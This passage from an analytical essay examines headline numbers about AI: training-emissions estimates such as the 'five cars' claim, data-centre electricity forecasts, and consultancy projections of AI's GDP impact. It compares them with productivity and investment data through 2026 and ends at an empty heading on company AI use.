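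These findings weaken the 2020 paper's boldest number, a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". Hernandez and Brown got it by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018. They called this step more speculative than the rest, and thought 25 was probably too low. But the multiplication assumes that a gain measured at AlexNet's size also applies to models trained with vastly more compute. If the most important ideas help mainly at large scale, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute, and measuring it on small models gives little information about the largest ones.

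### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Users mostly care about the cost of an answer, which depends on how much computing it takes and the price of that computing. Estimates of how fast this cost is falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch AI that found prices falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found a yearly drop by a factor of 24.5 on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. An average over such a range is little help in budgeting for a particular task.

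All of these figures hold the result fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did, but total spending has risen. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times what the company spent in 2023. Developers and their customers used the savings, and a great deal of new money, to buy more and better results.

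### The five cars

The best-known claim about AI's carbon emissions is that training one model emits as much as five cars over their lifetimes. It comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a paper on natural language processing. The paper estimated that one experiment at Google emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. It also estimated 192 pounds for training one large Transformer.

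Google's experiment was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs to find a better one. It produced a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. Its creators had reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues knew that a large Transformer took 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips, so they scaled this up:

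979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,000 hours.

They put the power draw of such a machine at 1,515 watts. They multiplied by 1.58, the world average for data centres in 2018, to cover cooling and other overheads, and by 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the US average. The estimate is therefore equivalent to training the large Transformer about 3,260 times on ordinary hardware in an average American data centre.

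Strubell and colleagues knew that Google had used its own chips, called TPUs. They gave a separate cost estimate for TPUs, about one-twentieth of the estimate for the P100s, but no carbon estimate, because Google had not published the TPUs' power draw.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to the missing data. Most of them worked at Google, and three had created the Evolved Transformer, so they had an interest in a low number. But they also showed their inputs, which anyone can multiply:

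200 chips × 208 watts × 6.8 days × 24 hours × 1.10 for overheads ≈ 7.5 megawatt-hours.

At 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the search's electricity use produced 3.2 tonnes of emissions, or about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. The 2019 estimate was 88 times that amount. Most of the error, a factor of 18.7, arose because the estimate assumed the search trained full-size models throughout, when it actually tested designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. Google's more efficient chips and data centre explain the remaining factor of 4.7. The carbon intensity of the electricity made little difference because it was about the same on the local grid as the US average.

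The figure for the search would not have described the training of a typical model even if it had been correct. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can reuse the result many times. Patterson and colleagues calculated that using the Evolved Transformer for one later chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces the belief that the figure applied to typical training to a widely shared tweet and the press coverage that followed.

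But the five-car figure soon became too low for the largest models. Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at 552 tonnes, nearly ten cars. GPT-3 took 108 times as much computing as the architecture search and 1.6 times as much electricity per operation. The carbon intensity of the electricity was almost the same, so the emissions were about 172 times as high. The "five cars" figure repeated in 2019 was 88 times too high for the architecture search, but within two years it was only about half the estimate for the leading language model.

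All these numbers cover the electricity used for training but not the manufacture of the chips. They also exclude running the finished model, which Nvidia and Amazon estimated at 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing at the time.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) makes its forecast in its title. Its case study found that, for a model of the same quality, the best choice of model, chips, data centre and location cut emissions 65-fold within two years of the Transformer's introduction. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth would cancel the saving in about 2.6 years. Electricity data for AI show no plateau so far, but they combine training with use and do not measure carbon directly.

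### Forecasting electricity from internet traffic

The electricity scenarios that newspapers quoted around 2018 did not begin with AI at all. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, a study from Huawei's Swedish subsidiary, projected the electricity use of phones, televisions, networks and data centres to 2030. For data centres, they multiplied each year's electricity use by the growth in data traffic and then subtracted an efficiency gain:

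electricity this year = electricity last year × growth in traffic × (1 − efficiency gain).

In the expected scenario, data centres used 196 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010, and traffic grew about 76-fold by 2030. Efficiency improved by 10% a year at first, but by only 5% a year from 2022, because Andrae and Edler expected Moore's law to run out. After 20 years, each unit of traffic would still need about a fifth of the original electricity:

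196 × 76 × 0.2 ≈ 3,000 TWh.

The best scenario, with less traffic and initial efficiency gains of 15% a year, came to 1,137 TWh. The worst, with more traffic and gains of 5%, came to 7,993 TWh.

The most alarming figure, 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, is the worst case for all communication technology, including making the devices. The projections for data centres alone ranged from 3% to 13%. Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic", and thought total use would probably fall between the best and expected scenarios. The expected scenario for data centres comes to 7.5% of world electricity, according to IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. This is probably where headlines such as TechCentral's *Data centres to consume 8% of world's electricity by 2030* (2020) come from. When the trade publication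 Data Center Dynamics traced the 8% and 20% figures to Andrae, he agreed they were too high and had already revised his predictions down.

### Why electricity use barely grew until 2018

There were no official national or global statistics on data-centre electricity use (AGCI, *March 2020 Research Review*, 2020), so every total came from a model. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues estimated use from the number of machines and the power each one draws. They criticised simple extrapolations from demand because these ignored gains in efficiency. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author, reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while the number of computing jobs they ran rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

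Servers became four times as energy-efficient while operators put about five times as many jobs on each one. Over the same period, storage drives came to need just over a tenth of the energy for the same amount of data, and cooling and other overheads shrank.

These data also show that data-centre traffic grew 11-fold in those eight years, or about 35% a year, faster than the 25% or so that Andrae and Edler had expected. But electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year, against 10% in their expected scenario and 15% in their best one. The traffic method underestimated efficiency gains by much more than it underestimated traffic growth, so its estimate of total electricity use was far too high.

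Errors in the efficiency rate compound, as errors in doubling times do. If the expected scenario had assumed an efficiency gain of 20% every year, it would have given about 170 TWh in 2030, less than in 2010. In 2019 Andrae tried several combinations of growth and efficiency rates and got results ranging from 146 to 1,495 TWh for 2030.

Koomey writes that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand after 2018, if industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency. Masanet and colleagues did not claim that electricity use would stay flat. At the pace of the previous eight years, demand would double in about three years, so Koomey's statement covered only the period to about 2021.

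### Whether the AI boom rescues the old scenarios

Data centres' electricity use has since risen sharply. It reached about 415 TWh in 2024 after growing 12% a year for five years, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, which reports figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total for 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17% in a year, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI grew 50% in 2025.

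A comparison of totals for the same year does not support the view that Andrae and Edler's projections were right but early. The table's scenario values for 2025 are interpolations that assume steady growth in traffic from 2020 to 2030.

| Data-centre electricity use (TWh) | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae and Edler, best scenario | 345 | about 590 | 1,137 |
| Andrae and Edler, expected scenario | 660 | about 1,360 | 2,967 |
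| Andrae and Edler, worst scenario | 1,200 | about 3,100 | 7,993 |
| Later estimates, and the IEA's projection for 2030 | 196–400 | 485 | 950 |

The range for 2020 comes from *How much energy do data centers use?*, which gives 196 TWh from Masanet and colleagues and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann, who leads another research group. Even after 2020 had ended, researchers' estimates for that year differed by a factor of two. The expected scenario was well above even the higher estimate. In 2025, actual use was about a third of the expected scenario and somewhat below the best scenario.

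It is too early to judge the scenarios for 2030. Electricity use would have to grow by about 44% a year from 2025 to reach the expected scenario, and by about 75% a year to reach the worst. The best scenario needs less than 19% a year, only slightly more than the growth in 2025, so it could still turn out about right. The IEA's projection is 16% lower than the best scenario in terawatt-hours. Both come to about 3% of world electricity, but these are shares of different world totals.

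If AI pushes the total up to 1,137 TWh, the match with Andrae and Edler's forecast will also owe much to luck. They derived electricity use from data traffic, which they expected to grow because of video and connected devices. Traffic is a poor measure of the electricity AI uses, because a model can perform an enormous amount of computing to produce a few kilobytes of text.

Efficiency has also kept improving, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, the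 amount of AI work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind, must have grown roughly 15-fold. This calculation is rough, since those data centres also train models, but it shows how total electricity use can rise quickly even as efficiency improves rapidly.

The same two factors make the IEA's own projection uncertain. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) had a base case of 945 TWh for 2030 and three alternatives that varied efficiency, the uptake of AI and energy bottlenecks. A year later the central figure had hardly changed, although technology companies had greatly increased their investment. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages, including those of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips, now limit how fast anyone can build. The agency therefore considers the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, but thinks demand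 could be higher than projected after 2030 if investment removes the bottlenecks and the energy-hungry uses of AI keep spreading.

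## How consultancies projected trillions of dollars in extra GDP

PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate took more steps to produce than any of the electricity projections, and some of those steps had less data behind them. PwC published the full method in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), a technical report released eight months after the headline figure. It projected that without the new AI, the world economy would grow about 3.0% a year, from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. With AI, GDP in 2030 would be up to 13.8% higher (rounded to 14% in the headline), and growth would average about 4.0% a year.

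PwC attributed $6.6 trillion of the projected gain, or 5.8% of GDP, to productivity. It attributed the other $9.1 trillion, or 8.0%, to consumption, because it expected people to buy more as AI improved products or tailored them to each buyer. PwC estimated the two parts separately and then fed both into a model of the world economy.

### Software and machinery in place of AI

To estimate AI's effect on productivity, PwC needed an elasticity, the percentage by which output per hour rises when the amount of AI per worker rises by 1%. Nobody had measured AI uptake by country and industry, so PwC used each industry's stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery per worker, taken from KLEMS, a family of productivity databases. The data covered 1997 to 2015, when very little of that capital was AI. The elasticity therefore measures how productivity responded to computers and machines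 in general. PwC acknowledged that it applies to AI only if AI affects productivity in much the same way.

The calculation related yearly changes in productivity to yearly changes in this capital. It allowed for other capital, research spending, education and each industry's own trend. One country represented each region. China's elasticity was 0.94, compared with 0.51 for the United States, 0.21 for the United Kingdom and 0.20 for Spain. Argentina, which represented Latin America, had an elasticity of 0.10, from only 12 observations. For South Korea, PwC gives 0.50 in the main text and 0.83 in the appendix.

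PwC also estimated elasticities for seven industries in each of five regions. Nine of these 35 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, even at the lenient 90% level. PwC reasonably kept them, because a point estimate is still the best guess available. But it set the two negative estimates to zero because it considered a negative effect of automation nonsensical. Random error makes some estimates too low and others too high, so correcting only the negative ones biases the total upwards. The bias is small here because the two estimates were −0.05 and −0.06.

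PwC then had to project how much AI each worker would have by 2030. Roughly,

rise in productivity = elasticity × growth in AI capital per worker.

AI capital per worker grows when companies automate jobs, because fewer workers then share the same capital. It also grows when companies spend some of the saved wages on more AI, or buy AI to help the remaining workers. PwC projected spending on AI to help workers by extending a straight-line trend fitted to 10 to 15 years of data.

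The number of automated jobs came from an earlier PwC study that used Frey and Osborne's occupation data. PwC assumed that companies would automate every job with a probability above 0.7 by 2030, although an estimate of automation risk covers only what machines could technically do. This assumption has a large effect because cutting workers raises AI capital per worker even if companies buy no new machines. If an industry loses a quarter of its workers, AI capital per worker rises by a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, that alone counts as a 17% productivity gain.

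The evidence is weakest for China, which has the largest projected gain, at $7.0 trillion or about 44% of the world total. PwC had no automation estimates for China, so it used South Korea's. The Chinese regression also failed a standard test of whether its equation had the right form, which PwC did not consider a serious problem because any such equation is an approximation. Chinese manufacturing and construction are projected to gain $2.5 trillion, more than any other industry in any region, but their elasticity of 0.44 was among the nine that PwC could not distinguish from zero.

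### Scores for 300 uses of AI

For the consumption part, PwC and the research organisation Fraunhofer collected about 300 uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The model used three of these scores, which covered personalisation, quality and time saved for the consumer. A 5 for quality meant the product could be a matter of life and death, such as a car that avoids accidents, while a 1 meant consumers would notice virtually no difference.

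Each industry's score was the average score of the uses collected for it. But PwC chose "the most attractive applications", so these averages probably exaggerate how much AI would improve an industry's typical product.

PwC had to make further assumptions to turn the scores into percentages. For personalisation, it used a Deloitte survey covering 15 kinds of product, including clothing, flights and soft drinks. On average, consumers were willing to pay 25% more for a personalised version. PwC applied the full premium to a score of 5 and none of it to a score of 1, and used a curve for the scores in between. A product got a 5 if it was a uniform commodity that AI could personalise, so PwC was assuming that AI would eventually achieve all the personalisation possible.

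The sector combining health, education and other public and personal services had the highest average score for personalisation, 4.3, and the largest projected gain, 21%. Deloitte's list had a category for health and wellness, but none for schools or public administration.

To calculate time saved, PwC estimated the hours available in a day using sleep data from a mobile app called Sleep Alarm. The sleep data hardly affected the total, because time savings contributed almost nothing to it.

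Quality mattered much more. There was little research on how much consumers would value a given improvement, so PwC asked members of its own UK economics team for the smallest effect they considered reasonable for each score. About half of the consumption gain, or roughly $4.5 trillion, depends on their answers. PwC described this method as less robust than the others. Asking for the smallest reasonable effect was sensible, but the team's estimates could still be too high.

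PwC excluded any technology that nobody had conceived of by 2017. This probably lowers the estimate, since AI can change a lot in the 13 years to 2030. It also makes the result harder to check, because some of AI's actual contribution to GDP in 2030 will come from technologies that the $15.7 trillion was not meant to cover. PwC counted customer-service chatbots among the uses of AI, but its full index is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what today's language models do falls within its scope.

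### How the inputs became GDP

PwC entered its estimates into a general equilibrium model as percentage changes, or "shocks". Such a model simulates an economy in which households, companies and governments respond to one another until supply matches demand in every market. The model used 2011 data on trade and production in 140 countries, and PwC grouped the data into seven regions and seven sectors.

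PwC phased in the shocks from 2017 to 2030 by averaging an S-curve with a straight line, because it thought the S-curve alone started and finished too slowly. It also delayed adoption in regions that scored low on the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by their conditions for innovation.

The model greatly changed the size of the effects. North America's direct productivity shock was 57%, but the productivity part of its GDP gain was only 6.7%. Much of the 57% presumably came from producing the same output with fewer workers, which adds nothing to GDP until those workers find other jobs.

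Better products alone also add little to GDP, because people cannot spend much more until their incomes rise or prices fall. In the model, most of the consumption gain comes from new companies. Higher profits attract them, their competition lowers prices, and consumers can then afford more. China gains more from this than other regions because its markets start out less competitive.

This result depends on new companies being able to enter markets as easily as before. PwC warned that companies with exclusive control of data might prevent that. None of PwC's tests varied this assumption, although most of the $9.1 trillion could depend on it.

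PwC lacked the data to model AI adoption in a large group of countries in Africa, Asia and Oceania, including India, so its model counted only their gains through trade. This simplification reduced the total, and PwC suggested that its figure could therefore be conservative.

### What the sensitivity tests left out

PwC ran three alternative scenarios, each with one changed assumption.

| Scenario | Gain in 2030 | Share of GDP | From productivity | From consumption |
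|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | $15.7 trillion | 13.8% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Effect on product quality 35% smaller | $15.2 trillion | 13.3% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Adoption starts later, then rises more steeply | $14.2 trillion | 12.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Adoption planned for 2030 arrives only in 2040 | $11.2 trillion | 9.8% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

Even the lowest result is more than two thirds of the main one, but this is limited evidence that the projection is sturdy. Two of the three tests change only the timing of AI's arrival, with its full estimated effect still assumed to occur eventually. The other reduces one input by about a third.

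PwC did not vary the elasticities, the job-automation study or the scores for the 300 uses, because it considered them more robust than the steps that turned them into model inputs. But the elasticities came from data that included little AI, and the two published values for one country, South Korea, differ by a factor of 1.7.

Testing one input at a time also misses how errors combine. The productivity estimate depends on at least four uncertain quantities: the elasticity, the share of jobs automated, spending on AI and the speed of adoption. If a result is the product of n independent quantities, and each is uncertain by a factor of f, the result is uncertain by a factor of about

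f^√n.

If a projection multiplies four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25, in either direction. Changing only one quantity would show a factor of 1.5. If all four errors pushed the result the same way, it would be wrong by a factor of about five.

If AI's effects on both productivity and products were half as big as PwC assumed, and GDP changed in proportion, the main scenario would give about $7.9 trillion in extra GDP. The slow-adoption scenario would give $5.6 trillion, half of PwC's lowest result.

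GDP would not change exactly in proportion to the inputs. When PwC tested a 35% cut to the quality effect, projected GDP fell by only $0.5 trillion, while a proportional change would have removed about $1.6 trillion. PwC explained this partly by changes in trade between regions. Such interactions are a good reason to vary several inputs together.

The true effect could also be larger than PwC's main estimate of $15.7 trillion. PwC itself thought the estimate might be conservative, but it tested no higher scenario. The words "up to" in the headline are misleading because they suggest that $15.7 trillion was the maximum.

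### The size of a prize

PwC cautions in both the technical report and its methodology page, *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, that the $15.7 trillion is the potential gain from AI, not a growth forecast. PwC added that AI would permanently raise the level of GDP but not the world's long-run growth rate, and that any faster growth would last only until 2030.

PwC had to assume that AI adopted after 2017 would have a bigger impact than the existing trend in order to treat the $15.7 trillion as an addition to a baseline built on past averages. If AI instead only replaces the fading contribution of older technologies, the world economy in 2030 could be worth $114 trillion, with AI still contributing $15.7 trillion. If all of AI's contribution is additional, the total would be about $130 trillion. Both totals are consistent with a $15.7 trillion contribution from AI, so world GDP in 2030 cannot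 show whether PwC estimated that contribution correctly.

PwC expected productivity gains in North America to begin almost immediately, grow quickly and peak around 2025. This timing is easier to check because it can already be compared with data, although the comparison still needs an estimate of what productivity would have been without AI.

In its conclusion, PwC warned against treating the results as "absolute outcomes", but in the same sentence expressed "strong confidence" in the estimated size of AI's impact. Its sensitivity tests were too narrow to justify that confidence.

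### McKinsey's simulation of companies

The McKinsey Global Institute began by estimating how quickly companies would take up five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, advanced machine learning and software that automates routine office processes. It counted a company as having adopted AI even if it only tested one of these technologies in a single part of its business, while full absorption meant using all five throughout the organisation. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies adopt at least one kind by 2030, but fewer than half fully absorb all five.

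A later survey that finds 70% of companies using AI would confirm only the easier part of the assumption. The projected gain also depends on how many companies go far beyond a pilot project, which such surveys may not measure.

The simulation models AI's impact through seven channels. Three cover how AI directly affects a company's productivity by changing the labour and other inputs it needs. The other four cover wider economic effects, including the costs of the transition, so the result is a net figure.

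Adding up the gains of individual companies would overstate the gain in world GDP, partly because early adopters of AI would take some of their extra business from other companies. McKinsey projected that companies that absorb AI early could double their cash flow by 2030, while those that never adopt it could lose about 20% of theirs. It also insisted that any estimate should include the costs borne by workers who move to new jobs and companies that reorganise.

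This leaves about $13 trillion by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. McKinsey based this figure on the average level of adoption and absorption in its simulation, a pace it described as relatively fast and at the high end of what other technologies had achieved. Slower absorption would reduce the gain even if McKinsey were right about AI's effect on each company.

McKinsey expected the gains to start slowly because companies first have to pay for AI and learn to use it. It expected competition and complementary changes in how companies work to speed them up later. It warned that it would be "a misjudgment" to read this "slow burn" as proof that AI's effect would be limited.

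### Accenture's new factor of production

Purdy and Daugherty of the consultancy Accenture estimated in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* that AI could double annual growth rates in 12 developed economies by 2035. "Double" was a loose summary. US growth would rise from 2.6% to 4.6% a year; Japan's would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.7%; and Britain's would rise by just over half, from 2.5% to 3.9%.

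The projected gain was so large mainly because of how Purdy and Daugherty modelled AI. Economists usually treat a new technology as a source of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. When Purdy and Daugherty did this, they calculated that AI would add $897 billion, or 3.8%, to US output in 2035. They then treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, reasoning that it can do work as people do and also takes the form of machines and software. This raised the gain to $8.3 trillion, or 35%, more than nine times as much.

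Purdy and Daugherty used Frey and Osborne's research to estimate how much work AI could do. They assumed that countries would achieve half of this technical potential, adjusted for each country's ability to absorb new technology. They presented 50% as a reasonable figure for the period but did not derive it from data. They also assumed that long-run employment would stay constant, which excludes one of the main risks, that people whose work AI takes over would not find other work.

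Frontier Economics, Accenture's partner in the modelling, projects large productivity gains "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly" in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*. The headline of Accenture's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), omits this important condition.

### Whether similar totals confirm each other

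PwC and McKinsey used different models but projected similar GDP gains, of 14% and 16% respectively. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), who blogs about innovation and technology, covered both reports within a few weeks. A reader who sees both figures might well take each as support for the other.

Agreement between models is real evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that two estimates are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of r. The uncertainty of their average, as a share of the uncertainty of either one, is then

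√((1 + r) ÷ 2).

Averaging two models' estimates gives a result about 29% less uncertain than a single estimate if their errors are independent, but only 5% less uncertain if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

These models' errors are probably correlated. PwC and Accenture both used Frey and Osborne's work to decide how much labour AI could replace. PwC and McKinsey both assumed that adoption would follow some form of S-curve and that much of it would happen by 2030. If companies adopt AI far more slowly, both totals will be too high. All three consultancies also sell advice to companies that want to use AI, which gives them a similar incentive to find large gains.

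The models also disagree about much of what lies beneath their totals.

| | PwC | McKinsey Global Institute | Purdy and Daugherty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | World | World | 12 developed economies |
| Main source of the gain | Better and more varied products | Adoption and absorption by companies | AI as a new factor of production |
| Assumed uptake | All jobs above a 0.7 probability automated, with regional delays | About 70% of companies adopt at least one kind of AI by 2030 | Half of technical potential |
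| Timing | North American productivity gains start at once and peak around 2025 | Slow start, with much larger gains by 2030 | Comparison made for 2035 |

More than half of PwC's gain comes from better products and the new companies that sell them. The rest is $6.6 trillion, about half of McKinsey's total, though the comparison is inexact because McKinsey also counted innovation, which can include better products. Even so, the two models reach their totals in such different ways that the similar results do not confirm either explanation of how AI raises GDP. The similar percentages also appear to be calculated from different base amounts.

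Accenture's figures match PwC's less closely. Accenture projected a 35% gain for the United States in 2035, while PwC projected 14.5% for North America in 2030. The extra five years explain only part of the difference, because PwC's gain would reach only about 21% by 2035 if it kept growing at the same average rate.

PwC cites a far lower estimate from a Facebook-funded 2016 study by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy. The study put AI's economic impact at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, or at most $295 billion a year on average, which is well under 1% of world GDP. It covered an earlier period and fewer kinds of benefit than PwC did, which explains some of the gap. Even so, the lower estimate is a reason to give less weight to the agreement between PwC and McKinsey.

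## What GDP, productivity and adoption data show so far

PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute both projected GDP gains for 2030, so it is too early to check either projection in full. But both also described how the gains would build up, which gives a rough estimate of how large they should be by now.

### What the projections imply for 2026

PwC's adoption path averages a straight line from 2017 to 2030 with a logistic S-curve. By 2026 the straight line has covered 9 of its 13 years. If the logistic curve has its midpoint in mid-2023 and a steepness of k, the share of the effect that should have arrived is

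½ × [9/13 + 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2.5k))].

An illustrative calculation suggests that about three quarters of the productivity shock should have reached the economy by now. A gentle curve (k = 0.5) gives 73% and a steep one (k = 1) gives 81%. Regions that PwC expected to adopt AI slowly would be further behind.

If GDP responded in proportion, AI's effect on productivity alone would already have raised North American GDP by about 5%. In PwC's own simulation, the productivity gains come faster and level off after about 2025, which would put the figure close to the 6.7% projected for 2030. Spread over nine years, these gains would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. The simulated gains from better products come later, so most of that part of the projection can't be tested yet.

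The McKinsey Global Institute expected small effects at first. One simple path that fits its figures has AI's contribution to growth rising steadily from 2019 to 2030, averaging 1.2 percentage points a year and ending at three times the average of the first five years. On that path, AI would have added about 0.7 points a year up to 2023 and would be adding about 1.4 points in 2026. The slow start McKinsey expected therefore explains weak data less well each year.

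### Growth and productivity since 2017

World GDP grew by about 2.7% a year from 2017 to 2025, according to World Bank figures at market exchange rates. PwC had projected 3.0% without the new AI and 4.0% with it. The pandemic explains much of the shortfall. Without 2020 and the 2021 rebound, growth averaged about 3.0%, matching PwC's baseline. World growth therefore shows no sign of an AI boost, but it can't rule one out without an estimate of what growth would have been without the new AI.

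US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better test because PwC expected North America to gain early. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about its average since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports much faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But single quarters often swing this much, and the two figures together imply an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

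Over a longer period, productivity growth has picked up, from an average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to about 2% since then. The extra half a percentage point is close to what PwC's North American figures imply, but whether it supports those figures depends on how much of it AI caused.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. They find that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

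PwC's broader definition of AI included machine vision and robotics, so some of the earlier pickup could in principle have come from those technologies. But few US companies were using AI of any kind at the time. The US Census Bureau put the share at 3.7% in September 2023.

Comparing industries leads to a similar conclusion. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), also from the Federal Reserve Board, sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity appears to have grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, than in the least exposed, which includes construction and hospitality. But the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. If AI were driving productivity, the gap in growth should have widened as AI use spread.

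The investment firm Apollo has been blunter. Its note *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* reports no sign of AI in total factor productivity. *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, also from Apollo, puts the financial payoff for other US companies at zero. Profit figures can't establish a zero payoff, because nobody knows what those companies would have earned without AI.

### Evidence that the gains have begun

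Some government economists have found a larger effect. Highfill and Samuels (2026) work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. The accounts have no line for AI, so in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* they estimated its effect indirectly from data on industries. In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The results were less robust when they assumed different dates for when AI became pervasive. This is a serious weakness because AI has spread so recently that moving the starting date by a year or two changes much of the evidence.

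The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming instead asked a sample of Americans how much working time generative AI saved them, and in late 2025 put the total at 1.6% of all working hours. They then used a standard model of production to estimate that AI might have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That is almost half a percentage point a year, close to the lower end of what PwC's path implies for North America. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved, and saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more.

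Experiments also support the optimists. Soto and colleagues note that studies of individual tasks consistently find gains from AI tools. However, a large gain on one task can be a small gain for the economy:

saving across the economy = share of hours AI affects × share of those hours saved.

If AI saves a fifth of the time on tasks that make up 6% of working hours, the total saving is 1.2% of working hours. Even that saving may not raise a company's output. Writing code faster, for example, helps a company little if the code then waits for review. Rinehart (2026) made the same point in testimony to the US Senate, and added that much depends on complementary investments.

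The statistics may also miss some real gains. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue, so a fall in prices can distort the figures. Soto and colleagues point out that past technologies of this kind raised measured productivity only years after the investment. These are good reasons not to treat small effects in 2026 as a forecast for 2030, but they do not support any particular projection, because they would apply equally whether AI's eventual effect were 2% or 20% of GDP.

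### Spending on data centres

AI spending also raises GDP whether or not the AI is useful, because the money a company spends building a data centre counts as investment, which is part of GDP. Any productivity gain comes later, when people use the AI to produce more.

AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth across three quarters in which the whole economy grew by about 2%, according to Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published in November 2026. Software and computers contributed the most. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, had earlier pointed to limited productivity gains, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. The two views are compatible because one concerns investment and the other productivity.

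Imports can change the sum considerably. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If a US company buys a $100,000 server made abroad, investment rises by $100,000 and so do imports, which leaves US GDP unchanged. The American construction workers who put up the building and the American programmers who write the software do add to GDP. An estimate that counts all AI investment without subtracting imports will therefore be too high. If Apollo's 1.3 points were such an estimate, and imports made up half of it, the net contribution would be 0.65 points, or about a third of growth instead of two thirds.

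Soto and colleagues tried to correct for this. They added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. The national accounts do not separate computers imported for data centres from those imported for consumers, so they scaled the trade figures by

capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods).

By one estimate, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but its net effect varied widely between quarters. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment's contribution. The estimate is rough because its categories include ordinary office computers and power equipment for factories.

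Even a perfect net figure would not show how much smaller the economy would be without AI, because some of the workers and money would have gone to other projects. The boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to affect overall US inflation, according to Carollo and colleagues, so part of the extra spending buys the same equipment at a higher price.

The contribution also depends on spending continuing to grow. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. These totals include a lot of spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If spending then stayed at $1,131 billion a year, its direct contribution to growth would fall to about zero. PwC and McKinsey projected gains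 mainly from using AI, so the construction boom is evidence of what investors expect, not of those gains.

### How many companies use AI

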